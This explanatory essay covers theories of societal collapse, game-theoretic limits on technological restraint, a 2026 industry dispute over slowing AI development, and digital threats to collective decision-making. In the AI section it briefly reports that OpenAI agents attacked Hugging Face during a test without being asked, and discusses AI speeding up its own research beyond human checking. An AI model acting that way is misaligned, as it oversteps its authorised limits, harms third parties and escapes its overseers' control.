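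The thresholds have other weaknesses. Shin and colleagues found them mainly by looking at graphs. Their six regions in the Americas leave out the Maya, the Aztecs and the city of Teotihuacan. The only American polity in the sample to pass the Information Threshold was the Inca empire, which ruled millions of people and kept its records on knotted cords instead of in writing. Either a large state needs less writing than the theory suggests, or the database scores the cords too low.

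*The two types of society* (2020) applied a different method to the Seshat data and largely confirmed earlier findings, including the division of societies into two broad clusters. But a new method can't correct errors in the data, and Shin and colleagues suspect that the cluster of simpler societies partly reflects when researchers began recording each region.

Decisions about missing data can change a result completely. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)* (Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos, 2026), a review of research that applies mathematical models to history, describes a 2019 *Nature* paper on religion that used Seshat data and that its authors later retracted. The team had treated most of the missing records as evidence that people did not yet believe in moralising gods. When critics used only the observed data, the result reversed. The review also notes that Seshat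 overrepresents large and complex polities, and small societies that broke up early are the most likely to be missing.

Other researchers have tested whether states become more fragile with age, as they should if costs build up the way Tainter describes. In 2011, the complexity scientist Samuel Arbesman found that the lifespans of 41 empires fitted a constant risk of collapse, with old empires no more likely to collapse than young ones. In 2023, Marten Scheffer and colleagues studied 324 premodern states and found that the risk rose for about two centuries and then levelled off. The larger study gives Tainter some support, but changes other than rising administrative costs could also explain the increase.

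### Drought, invasion and greedy elites

Drought is the most popular rival explanation. A long dry period around 2200 BC coincided with the end of the Akkadian Empire in Mesopotamia, and several severe droughts struck the Maya lowlands between about 800 and 1000. Lack of rain can ruin a farming state even if its people coordinate well. But Maya cities in the drier north, such as Chichen Itza, grew while southern ones emptied, so drought can't be the whole explanation. Trade routes, warfare or how kings justified their rule may account for the difference.

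Invasion has similar limits as an explanation. The Huns drove other peoples towards the Roman frontier, and both halves of the empire had to fight them. The east was easier to defend because the walls of Constantinople and the narrow sea beside it protected its richest provinces from invaders in Europe. Geography may therefore explain much of the difference between the two halves.

Other researchers blame conflict among elites. Under structural-demographic theory, which the sociologist Jack Goldstone began and the complexity scientist Peter Turchin developed, a state becomes unstable when living standards fall, too many ambitious people compete for too few elite positions, and the government runs short of money. Such competition is a coordination failure among the people who run the state. However, Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos found that only two of 35 works on the theory set out to test it,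 and one of those was by researchers checking their own forecast. They also cite a study of 168 historical crises, which found that one consequence of a crisis, such as civil war, did little to predict others, such as population loss. The study concluded that there is no typical crisis, which makes any single explanation less likely.

In *Goliath's Curse* (2025), Luke Kemp, who studies catastrophic risks, argues that inequality is central to collapse. He uses "Goliaths" to mean large societies built on domination, which he says arise where rulers can seize stored grain, control the best weapons and stop people from leaving. As elites take more and fight over it, ordinary people become poorer and less willing to defend the state, until a drought or invasion that it could once have survived brings it down. Like Tainter, Kemp describes a society that slowly loses its resilience, but he blames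 what rulers take for themselves, whereas Tainter blames the resources spent on solving problems. These causes are hard to tell apart in the evidence because the same taxes usually paid for both public needs, such as forts, and rulers' luxuries, such as palaces.

### Did anything really collapse?

*Questioning Collapse* (2009), edited by the archaeologist Patricia McAnany and the anthropologist Norman Yoffee, is largely a reply to Jared Diamond's bestseller *Collapse* (2005), which argued that several societies failed because they damaged their environment or responded badly to its problems. *Questioning Collapse* argues that although states often end, whole peoples rarely do. The word "collapse" can hide how people moved, adapted and reorganised, and can make peoples who still exist, such as the Maya, seem to have vanished.

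Easter Island was Diamond's most famous case. He argued that the islanders cut down their forests and then suffered war, famine and a population crash before Europeans could have caused these disasters. The archaeologists Terry Hunt and Carl Lipo argue in *Questioning Collapse* that rats helped to destroy the palms by eating their seeds, and that foreign ships brought the disaster. Slave raiders took about 1,500 people in the 1860s, and disease killed many others. Only 111 islanders remained in 1877. A 2024 study of ancient DNA found no sign of an earlier crash, which supports Hunt and Lipo.

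Some people live better after a state falls. Kemp points out that people in former Roman lands grew taller, which suggests better food or less disease. They also paid less tax and could farm more land each. But survivors' skeletons don't account for people who died young or were never born. In *The Fall of Rome and the End of Civilization* (2005), the archaeologist Bryan Ward-Perkins describes how living standards fell. In much of the west, good pottery and tiled roofs became rare even for the rich, and cattle became smaller. The city of Rome had depended on grain shipped from Africa, and its population fell from several hundred thousand to a few tens of thousands. Country people who grew their own food could gain from the end of the empire, but city people who depended on people far away had much more to lose.

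Diamond reviewed *Questioning Collapse* himself and complained that it made real disasters sound like successful adaptation. He has a point about the southern Maya cities, whose people did not all move elsewhere. But his critics are right that a historian has to say what collapsed and for whom.

### Cause, symptom or another name?

If collapse means losing the arrangements that connect specialised roles, every collapse includes a loss of coordination by definition, so naming that loss as the cause explains nothing. Coordination failure can be a cause only if it comes first, while the society still has the means to feed and defend itself.

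Rome in the third century comes close to meeting this test. Between 235 and 284 it had more than twenty emperors, most of whom died violently. Armies that could have held the frontiers left to fight each other, and large regions in the west and east broke away under their own rulers. The empire had enough soldiers and farmland, but its commanders could not agree on who should rule. Yet it reunited, and the western half lasted for two more centuries, so even this severe coordination failure was not enough to cause collapse.

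Western generals fought civil wars again in the fifth century. This time, invaders settled in the provinces whose taxes had paid for the army, so a victorious emperor could no longer rebuild it. The generals' failure to cooperate made these losses worse, so it was probably a contributing cause of the collapse, alongside invasion and a shrinking budget. In other cases, such as the disappearance of Greek writing, coordination failure looks like a symptom of collapse. None of the statistical studies can separate causes from symptoms across many societies, because their records are too coarse to show what failed first.

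### From farming empires to industrial states

Industrial societies differ from ancient ones in ways that make collapse less likely. Fossil fuels gave them far more energy than any harvest could, and Tainter accepted that a new energy source or invention can raise the return on complexity again. He also doubted that a modern state can collapse alone, since its neighbours or international lenders would step in or take it over. He did see signs of falling returns, and in 2010 he reported with Deborah Strumsky and José Lobo that American inventors were averaging fewer patents each than in the 1970s. But patents are a poor measure of useful knowledge, and the economic historian E. L. Jones was not convinced by the pessimism about modern costs in Tainter's book.

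Other differences would make a collapse worse. Perhaps eight or nine in ten people in an ancient empire worked the land, compared with a few in a hundred in rich countries today. Few modern city-dwellers could feed themselves if the failures that spread through Texas in 2021 lasted for months across a continent. *Computing, Complexity and Degrowth* (Girard, Rio and Couillet, 2025) applies Tainter's definition to digital technology, arguing that it lets societies become more complex by using more and more energy and materials, and then makes that complexity hard to undo. The most advanced phone chips, for example, depend on machines from a single Dutch company. The paper identifies a dependence that Rome didn't have, but it doesn't measure whether the benefits are keeping up with the growing use of energy and materials.

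The Soviet Union may be the closest industrial comparison. When it broke up in 1991, factories lost the planners who had matched them with suppliers, many of which were now in other countries. Russian output fell roughly 40% by 1998, and male life expectancy dropped from about 64 years in 1990 to under 58 in 1994. Broken coordination was again only part of the cause, along with falling oil income, rushed reforms and heavy drinking. But electricity and railways mostly kept running, many families grew their own potatoes, and new governments took over the old ministries within weeks.

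## Can societies decide which technologies to build?

The most advanced phones depend on machines made by one Dutch company, though nobody voted for this. Such dependence usually results from thousands of separate decisions by engineers, firms and customers, and several twentieth-century writers concluded that societies cannot collectively choose how technology develops. They had different reasons, and evidence against one reason often doesn't affect the others.

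### Efficiency, habit, timing and blame

In *The Technological Society* (1954), the French sociologist Jacques Ellul argued that once people judge methods by their efficiency, they no longer really choose between them. A surgeon who knows that one operation saves more patients than another, for example, has nothing left to decide. Ellul used the word "technique" for any method that people have worked out rationally for the sake of efficiency, so it covers filing systems and advertising as well as machines. He also argued that new methods create problems that require further methods, so technique keeps growing without a plan.

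Which technology is most efficient depends on the goal. The surgeon's case is convincing because everyone in the operating theatre wants the same thing. Cars are efficient for crossing empty countryside but not a crowded city, and a council that wants clean air will rank them differently from one that wants short journeys. Ellul thought people in technical societies gradually stop asking what they want and ask only what works. That would be a habit, which can vary between places and change.

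The American political theorist Langdon Winner looked more closely at such habits in *Autonomous Technology* (1977). He described "reverse adaptation", in which people adjust their goals to suit the means they already have. For example, a power company may build large plants to meet demand and then advertise electric heating to keep them running. Winner also pointed out that technologies bring requirements with them. A country that adopts the car soon needs roads, filling stations, insurers and traffic police, although nobody chose all of these together. He thought Victor Frankenstein's real mistake was to abandon his creature. Winner was therefore less fatalistic than his title suggests, since people who lose control mainly through neglect could keep more of it by paying attention.

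Paying attention may not help if the harm isn't visible yet. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described a dilemma. People can change a technology cheaply while it is new, but they can't yet foresee its harms. By the time they can see them, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Leaded petrol went on sale in the United States in 1923, and carmakers and refineries built their products around it. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

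But ignorance was only part of the problem with lead. Doctors such as Alice Hamilton warned in the 1920s that it would poison the public, but they couldn't prove harm at low doses or make the industry wait for proof. Collingridge recommended choosing technologies that people can correct later, such as many small power plants instead of a few huge ones that take a decade to build.

The German sociologist Ulrich Beck, who wrote *Risk Society* (1986), thought modern societies divide responsibility so finely that nobody bears it, which he called "organised irresponsibility". In one of his examples, dust from a lead crystal factory fell on a Bavarian town whose residents had rashes and headaches. The presence of three other glass factories nearby that gave off the same pollutants helped protect each factory from the law, because it was hard to prove which had caused which harm. The judge therefore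 offered to drop the charges for a fine of 10,000 marks.

New technologies can spread in a similar way. A scientist publishes a result, a firm develops it, investors pay for it, an official checks it against a standard that someone else wrote, and customers buy it. Each of them can truthfully say that others made the decision. A similar division of responsibility, on a smaller scale, led to the deaths of the squirrels at Schiphol. However, a legislature can remedy Beck's problem by making every polluter liable for all of the damage.

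### When declining means losing

Rivals could leave a society little choice even if it paid attention, acted early and assigned responsibility clearly. As Murphy argued about fire and farming, those who decline a useful technology lose out to those who adopt it. His blog, Do the Math, calls such technologies "obligate", a term taken from the speaker Daniel Schmachtenberger, and gives the example of a wooden warship of Napoleon's time fighting a modern battleship. A country that refused to build battleships couldn't remain a naval power.

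The political scientists Morgan MacInnes, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe apply this reasoning to the state itself in *Anarchy as Architect* (2024). They argue that competition pushes states towards the internal structures that compete best, and that technology helps determine which structures those are. The usual example is early modern Europe, where cannon, fortresses and large armies cost so much that rulers who could tax and borrow had a great advantage. Poland's nobles resisted paying for a large army, and by 1795 its neighbours had divided up the whole country. The pressure is weaker on states protected by mountains, a sea or strong allies, which can survive with structures that would be fatal elsewhere.

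A numerical example shows how competition can defeat restraint. Suppose two countries could each build a powerful new technology or hold back. The table shows what one country gets in each case.

| | Other country restrains | Other country builds |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 4 | 0 |
| **Build** | 5 | 2 |

The two countries face the same prisoner's dilemma as the two towns pumping groundwater. Each does better by building, whatever the other does, so both build and get 2 each instead of the 4 each they would get if neither built.

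Now suppose inspectors can detect a secret project, and penalties cut the lone builder's payoff from 5 to 3. If p is the probability that the other country restrains, the average payoffs are

restrain: 4p

build: 3p + 2(1 − p) = p + 2

Restraint yields more when 4p > p + 2, that is, when p is above two-thirds. More generally, if the lone builder gets L < 4, restraint yields more when p is above 2/(6 − L).

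| Lone builder's payoff | Restraint pays if the other's chance of restraining is above |
|---|---|
| 5 | Never |
| 3.5 | 80% |
| 3 | 67% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 0 | 33% |

Inspections and penalties therefore don't guarantee restraint. They turn the prisoner's dilemma into a game of trust like the one Van Huyck and colleagues gave their students, so two suspicious countries may still both build. As in those experiments, cooperation is harder in larger groups. With six countries, if a single builder is enough to spoil the agreement, each country must be about 92% confident that each of the other five won't build, to be about two-thirds confident that none of them will (0.92⁵ is about two-thirds).

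Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, questioned the payoffs in *Technology Roulette* (2018). He argued that armed forces too easily confuse technological superiority with security. New military technologies can cause accidents, interact in ways nobody planned, or lead an enemy to misread a situation, and the people who supervise them may understand too little or react too late. If a country expects accidents to lower its payoff from building alone by 2 on average, that payoff falls from 5 to 3, even without inspectors.

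Relying on the fear of accidents has two problems. The country that worries least about accidents is the most likely to build, and an escaped pathogen or computer virus can also harm a country that held back. Danzig accepted that the United States would keep seeking superiority, but he wanted it to plan for accidents and to share reporting systems and safety measures even with its adversaries.

### Restraint that held, and restraint that partly held

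Countries have sometimes given up technologies they were able to build, which is hard to explain if technological development is inevitable. In 1969 President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme without asking for anything in return. Officials doubted that germs were reliable weapons, and a country with nuclear arms had little to gain from developing a cheap alternative that poorer countries could copy. The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972, and nearly every country has now joined it.

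But the convention has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its own programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Some Soviet scientists later said they had assumed the Americans were cheating too. In terms of the example, American leaders thought the lone builder's payoff was low, while Soviet leaders thought it was higher, expected no penalty and had little trust in the other side.

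Nuclear weapons are a harder test because they are so useful to the countries that have them. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. Nine have them today. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 brought inspectors into civilian nuclear plants, and American protection gave countries such as West Germany and Japan less reason to build bombs. South Africa built six and then dismantled them. The treaty is unequal, since it allowed five powers to keep their weapons, and it has not always worked: North Korea left it and tested a bomb in 2006. Still, most governments that could have built nuclear weapons decided not to.

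Restraint over editing the genes of human embryos has depended less on treaties. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited, hoping to make them resistant to HIV. Other scientists condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. Françoise Baylis and colleagues reported in 2020 that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, five of them with exceptions, and that no country explicitly allowed it. Countries give up little by holding back, because any national advantage would take a generation to appear and couples can often avoid passing on a disease by testing embryos instead. If editing becomes safe and useful, countries will have more reason to lift their prohibitions.

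Sometimes a society that gives up a technology loses little to its competitors. Austria finished building a nuclear power plant at Zwentendorf, but in 1978 its voters decided by 50.5% to 49.5% against switching it on. The decision cost money, but Austria could get electricity in other ways, and no enemy gained an advantage.

These cases rule out the claim that a technology is certain to spread once people know how to build it. They also suggest that restraint is most likely to last where building a technology alone brings little benefit, or where others can see it being built and respond. Nobody can say how often restraint succeeds in general, because people forget many of the technologies that nobody pursued.

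### Who chose the refrigerator?

Historians have also found choices behind technologies that now look inevitable. Ruth Schwartz Cowan described one in *More Work for Mother* (1983). In the 1920s, American households could buy gas refrigerators, which had no motor and ran silently. Electric refrigerators came to dominate the market. Cowan thought an important reason was that large companies such as General Electric had far more money to develop and advertise them, and would also profit from selling more electrical equipment.

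David Noble's *Forces of Production* (1984) gives a more political account of how machine tools were automated. After the Second World War, engineers had two ways to automate a metal-cutting machine. They could record a skilled machinist's movements and play them back, or write the instructions in an office. Noble argued that managers preferred written instructions partly because these took control away from the machinists. But the US Air Force paid for much of the development of the written method, and it needed aircraft parts with complicated shapes that a machinist would have struggled to cut by hand. Efficiency may therefore explain more of the outcome than Noble allowed.

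This history is good evidence against Ellul's view, since more than one design worked and people with a stake in the outcome chose between them. It is weaker evidence that societies can choose, because company managers and military officers made the decisions, and householders and machinists had little say. The historian Thomas Hughes offered a compromise that resembles Collingridge's dilemma. He thought society shapes a large technical system while it is young, but that the system gains "momentum" as people invest money, training and careers in it.

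### The 2026 dispute over slowing AI

In 2026, people who build advanced AI began to argue publicly that competition was pushing them to move faster than was safe. They were especially worried that AI would soon do most of the research needed to build better AI, and so could advance faster than anyone could check it. In June Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, called for an option to slow or pause development, provided that the leading companies took part and that there was a credible way to show they had slowed, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. A day earlier OpenAI, its main rival, had argued that democratic governments should set the rules, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

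An open letter signed by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), followed on 28 July. It describes "intense competitive pressure" on each company and country not to slow down alone, and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing the automation of AI research. The signatories wanted these tools ready in case they became necessary, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet, as Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

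Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma. The comparison is useful, but some of the letter's signatories seem to have had a game of trust in mind. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the letter helped establish common knowledge that coordination might be needed. Such knowledge can help in a game of trust, though it changes nothing in a true prisoner's dilemma.

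In September Anthropic's chief executive went further and said that companies should slow down now. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and in July a large group of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that act on their own) had attacked the company Hugging Face during a test, although nobody had asked them to. Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He believes that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps:

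1. Companies let outside evaluators work inside them with access similar to an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Amodei says some agreements between companies are legally difficult and would need government support, since rivals agreeing to hold back their products is generally suspect under competition law.

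Other companies' leaders responded, and the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Sam Altman of OpenAI also promised to admit evaluators. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk, who runs xAI, agreed with Amodei. Musk later added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new abilities from the public, according to the same article. This would protect the public from some misuse, but companies would still race to develop new abilities internally.

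Governments were less receptive. The newsletter writer Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump refused a slowdown, arguing that whoever wins in AI wins overall, and that China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold China back. Trump and six companies then signed a voluntary accord on safety controls, and the United States and China set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, but neither measure limits how fast anyone may develop AI.

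### What the companies did next

Two companies say they have since slowed down on their own. In September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei said the company wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment (how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend), and that no security incident had caused the delay. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research to make later models more capable.

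In the simple prisoner's dilemma, nobody holds back alone, so these delays may mean that company leaders fear accidents, as Danzig hoped, or expect other gains, such as a better reputation. The companies may also have lost little by delaying. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders can't verify Anthropic's delay, since only the company knew the original date, and that the company kept releasing products throughout the autumn. But it accepts that there was some delay, because Anthropic had mentioned one of more than a month in a document for investors, where a false statement could bring legal trouble.

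In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that voluntary promises are not enough and proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators, limit how quickly companies can use AI to improve AI, and pace frontier AI development more generally. The legal waiting period would be 60 to 90 days, compared with the 14 days Anthropic has adopted for itself. He rejects a complete halt as neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and he expects AI to bring great benefits in medicine and other fields.

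A few hours later, OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*. It calls for limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and for companies to show that their safeguards are good enough before passing each level of capability. It suggests measuring capability partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. OpenAI complains that it makes such decisions without knowing whether other labs follow similar standards.

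External audits may soon reduce some of that uncertainty by showing each company whether its rivals are careful. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the six companies that had signed the accord met with the White House on 3 December. They agreed to hire external auditors of model safety by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. But an auditor who checks safety controls doesn't necessarily check speed, and a voluntary accord provides no way to punish a company that races ahead.

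An earlier proposal, *Coordinated Pausing*, describes four ways to organise a pause. Developers can act voluntarily under public pressure, agree among themselves, submit to a shared auditor, or obey a law that requires them to test their models and stop when they find dangerous abilities. The delays of 2026 were voluntary, and the accord adds auditors but no rule about when to stop.

### Whose choice would it be?

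Even a successful agreement among AI companies might not give society a choice. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but doubts that the industry should regulate itself. He notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. He also denies that any future for AI is inevitable, because regulation changes what is profitable. If six companies agreed on a pace and kept to it, they would have collective control as Chin and colleagues define it, but the public might have none.

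Amodei defends Anthropic's role by arguing that a careful company at the front can start a "race to the top". As evidence, he says that when recruits tell other firms they chose Anthropic for one of its safety practices, those firms soon become interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that a company which races to lead on safety also makes the others race. Both effects are plausible, and Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the field, but nobody has measured which effect is larger.

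Rivalry with China is the most common reason for refusing to slow AI development. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese labs are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow them closely. Chinese labs learn from American models, copy proven American methods, and sometimes obtain secrets. If American labs held back new models for six months, Chinese labs would lose about six months of material to learn from, so the gap might hardly change. Limits on computing power would reduce the American lead, but probably not eliminate it.

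In the example's terms, a country that depends on following its rival can't gain the full 5 when the rival stops. The ChinaTalk estimate therefore makes it more reasonable for the United States to slow down without waiting for a treaty. But the estimate describes how Chinese labs work now, and they could learn to do more on their own during a long slowdown. American officials may also doubt the estimate, and a government that still expects its rival to gain the full 5 will keep building.

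## Have digital media made collective decisions harder as more comes to depend on them?

Governments decide whether to race partly by what they believe about their rivals. Citizens' beliefs matter in a similar way when a crisis response needs millions of people to take part. Seger, Avin and colleagues (2020), in *Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies*, use the term "epistemic security" for a society's ability to protect the processes by which people produce reliable information, distribute it and use it in decisions. Seger and colleagues identify four threats to it:

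1. Adversaries, and "blunderers" who mean no harm, can interfere with decisions more easily than in the past.
2. People have too much information to attend to all of it, so essential messages may not reach them, and publishers gain by putting attention before accuracy.
3. Closed communities that reject any challenge to their views form quickly and last.
4. New technologies make it harder to judge whether a source is trustworthy.

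These threats can reinforce each other. People who are short of attention rely on shortcuts. Seger's *Exploring epistemic security* describes two: believing what many others seem to believe, and checking whether friends and family agree. These shortcuts usually work, but someone with enough automated accounts can make a claim look widely believed. The shortcuts can also fail when nobody is trying to deceive. In 2017, after two men had a shouting match on an Underground platform at Oxford Circus in London, false reports of gunfire spread on Twitter and Christmas shoppers stampeded.

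### Why a known remedy may not be enough

Bad information can stop people from acting together even when experts know what to do. *Tackling misinformation during crisis*, a summary by CSER, the Cambridge research centre that led the 2020 work, points out that collective action is less likely if people don't share a belief about the crisis or the proposed response. Suppose a city has to cut its water use by 20% to get through August. Everyone knows how to use less water, but if a third of households change nothing because they think the shortage is a trick to raise prices, the rest have to cut their use by 30%, and some of them will give up when they see green lawns next door.

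People who recognise a falsehood may therefore still have to respond to it. Seger (2026), in *Why Crisis Resilience Depends on Epistemic Security*, describes how rumours on WhatsApp in 2019 led customers of Britain's Metro Bank to withdraw their money although the bank was solvent. A customer who knew it was solvent still had a reason to withdraw hers if she expected enough others to believe the rumour, because no bank keeps enough cash to repay everyone at once. She faced the same "strategic uncertainty" that caused the large groups of students to fail in Van Huyck and colleagues' experiments. Deposit insurance, which repays customers of a failed bank up to a limit, makes such runs less likely even if nobody corrects the rumour.

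### Imagining crises in advance

Seger and colleagues studied these problems in workshops where participants explored six imaginary crises: a pandemic, the character assassination of a public figure, a fake news campaign by a state, an economic collapse, ethnic cleansing, and "epistemic babble", in which most people can no longer tell truth from fiction. For each crisis, they mapped who was trying to disrupt the response, who was trying to carry it out, and how both groups influenced the public. They then looked for places to intervene.

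Their recommendations include making it more costly to spread falsehoods, helping people recognise trustworthy sources, and watching for attacks during a crisis. They warn against treating the threats separately, because a solution to one can make another worse. For example, CSER suggests fining news organisations that skip minimum fact-checks, but such fines might also discourage a local paper from printing an early warning that it can't yet confirm.

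Seger (2026) applies similar methods to newer threats in *Epistemic Security for Crisis Resilience*, a report for the British think tank Demos. Thirty experts met in September 2025 and developed four scenarios. In one, a hostile state spends months spreading exaggerated stories about British banks. Investigators then discover small but real thefts from accounts, which the state's agents present as evidence of a cover-up. Frightened customers overload the banking apps, and when one bank needs emergency support from the Treasury, people take it as proof that the system is collapsing. The other scenarios are a chemical attack falsely blamed on a minority, a legal system that can't rely on its digital records, and a foreign power that exploits a country's dependence on its technology.

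The experts found no single solution. They chose seven areas for government attention:

- local and regional news
- media literacy
- ways to verify where content came from
- cybersecurity
- management of AI risks
- crisis procedures for online platforms
- emergency plans that cover information as well as physical damage

Seger cites the English riots of 2024 as a real case. After a 17-year-old killed three girls at a dance class in Southport, false stories that he was a Muslim asylum seeker spread online, and a crowd attacked the local mosque the next day. Seger blames the spread of these rumours on a delay in official information. But police had said early on that the suspect was born in Cardiff, and riots continued to spread for days after a judge let the press name him. Faster information might have helped, but many rioters probably didn't believe the official account or didn't care.

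Scenarios can reveal weaknesses, but they are poor evidence about how likely a crisis is. The newsletter post *dinner parties and information ecosystems* (distillations/constellations, 2026) notes that a 2018 scenario anticipated a pandemic with widespread disinformation. This was useful, but epidemics have brought rumours for centuries. During the cholera epidemic of 1832, crowds in Liverpool rioted because they thought doctors were killing patients to get bodies for dissection.

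### When a society needs more agreement than before

In *Should Epistemic Security Be a Priority GCR Cause Area?* (GCR stands for global catastrophic risk), Seger (2023) argues that societies face a rising "threshold level of epistemic security", the level they need to prepare for and respond to their risks. If the threshold rises faster than the actual level, a gap can open even while information improves.

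Vaccination shows how this could happen. Suppose each person infected with a new disease would pass it to R others if nobody were immune, and that a vaccine prevents both infection and transmission in a share E of those who take it. If a share c of the population takes it, each case leads to R(1 − cE) new ones. The outbreak shrinks if this number is below 1, which requires

c > (1 − 1/R)/E

The table takes E as 95% and assumes that better information persuades more people to take the vaccine each time.

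| | R | Share who must take the vaccine | Share who take it | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First disease | 3 | 70% | 75% | +5 points |
| Second disease | 5 | 84% | 80% | −4 points |
| Third disease | 8 | 92% | 85% | −7 points |

The public is better informed in the third outbreak than in the first, but it fails to stop the disease because doing so requires more people to cooperate.

Technology can also reduce how much public agreement is needed to deal with a danger. Once a city chlorinates its water, its residents no longer need to agree about what causes cholera. Whether the need for agreement is rising overall depends on which dangers are growing and how many of them people can deal with without wide public agreement.

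The Canadian political scientist Thomas Homer-Dixon made a similar argument in *The Ingenuity Gap* (2000). He used "ingenuity" to mean ideas that help solve practical problems, including social ones such as how to design a court or a market. He argued that societies need more of it as they become larger, faster and more complicated, and that the supply may not keep up even if it grows. The two gaps are different but can overlap. A country that has a good vaccine but can't persuade people to take it has enough technical ingenuity but too little epistemic security. Homer-Dixon might say that it also lacks the social ingenuity to build health services people trust.

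Both gaps are hard to measure, because the amount a society needs and the amount it has must be in the same units. Researchers can count patents, but a simple idea, such as washing hands before delivering a baby, may save more lives than a thousand patents. They can survey trust in government, but more trust isn't always better, since citizens are right to distrust corrupt officials. *Verification, deliberation, accountability* sets out a framework from Demos that classifies democracies as functioning, hollowing out, or only simulated, but a country's category wouldn't show whether it could handle a particular emergency.

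A more practical approach is to pick one decision, work out how many people have to act and by when, and compare that with how many do. In England, about 92% of two-year-olds had received the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine in the mid-1990s, close to the 95% that health officials wanted. In 1998 *The Lancet* published a paper by the doctor Andrew Wakefield, which it later retracted, suggesting a link between the vaccine and autism. By 2003–04 the share vaccinated had fallen to about 80%. This gap is measurable, but newspapers and television did most to spread the scare, and Facebook began only in 2004. Researchers would need many such measurements, over several decades, to show whether gaps are becoming larger or more common.

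### How networks can change a group's decisions

Digital networks may do damage in new ways, even if older media could do similar damage. In *Stewardship of global collective behavior*, Bak-Coleman, Alfano and colleagues (2021) argue that communication technology has changed human groups faster than anyone has come to understand the consequences. Their fields include biology, psychology and philosophy, and they draw on research on both animal and human groups. Hendrix (2021), in *Study of Social Media, Collective Behavior Should be a 'Crisis Discipline'*, describes the four changes that worry them.

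The 2021 paper estimates that the scale of human collective behaviour has grown roughly a hundred million times since people lived in small bands. Size alone can affect whether a group decides accurately, reaches a clear majority, or cooperates. In the effort game, for example, pairs coordinated easily and large groups did not. But a person online doesn't deal with billions of people at once, so the size of the whole network may matter less than who is connected to whom.

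Digital media have also changed who is connected to whom. People can find others like themselves anywhere in the world, which helps people with rare diseases but also extremists. The structure of a network can bias a vote even when everyone in it has equal influence. In *Information gerrymandering and undemocratic decisions* (2019), Alexander Stewart and colleagues divided people into two equal parties and let each person see how some of the others intended to vote. Players earned most if their own party won a large majority, less if the other party did, and nothing if there was a deadlock. Experiments with 2,520 people confirmed that arranging who saw whose intentions could shift the result, by making many members of one party think they were losing and switch sides to avoid a deadlock. When both parties had this kind of advantage over some of their opponents, the groups tended to deadlock.

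Digital messages also travel further without changing. Gossip used to become garbled with each retelling. Hendrix reports that similar noise and decay help stop false alarms from spreading in schools of fish. Suppose each person who hears a rumour passes it to 1.2 others on average. If a fifth of the retellings are too garbled to pass on, the average falls to 0.96 and the rumour dies out. If every copy is perfect, each round reaches 20% more people than the last, and the twentieth reaches about 38 times as many people as the starting group. Accurate copying helps true warnings spread in the same way.

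It also means that more people depend on the same sources. If n people guess a quantity, each with a typical error of s, and their errors have a correlation of r, the typical error of their average is

s√(r + (1 − r)/n)

If each guess is typically wrong by 20 (s = 20) and the errors are independent (r = 0), the average of 100 guesses is typically wrong by 2, and the average of 10,000 by 0.2. If the errors have a correlation of 0.1, the same averages are typically wrong by 6.6 and 6.3. The 10,000 people are then no more accurate than ten people with independent errors, so larger groups decide better only if their members know different things.

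Finally, algorithms select much of what people see, usually to keep them online. What users click on affects what platforms show them next, which in turn affects what they click on, so small early differences can grow. The sociologists Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts demonstrated this kind of feedback with 14,341 people in 2006. They let visitors to a website download songs by unknown bands. They divided most of the visitors among eight separate "worlds", where people could see how often others in their world had downloaded each song. The gap between hits and flops was larger than among visitors who saw no download counts, and different songs became hits in different worlds. One song came first of 48 in one world and 40th in another. Very good songs rarely did badly, but quality didn't determine which song came first.

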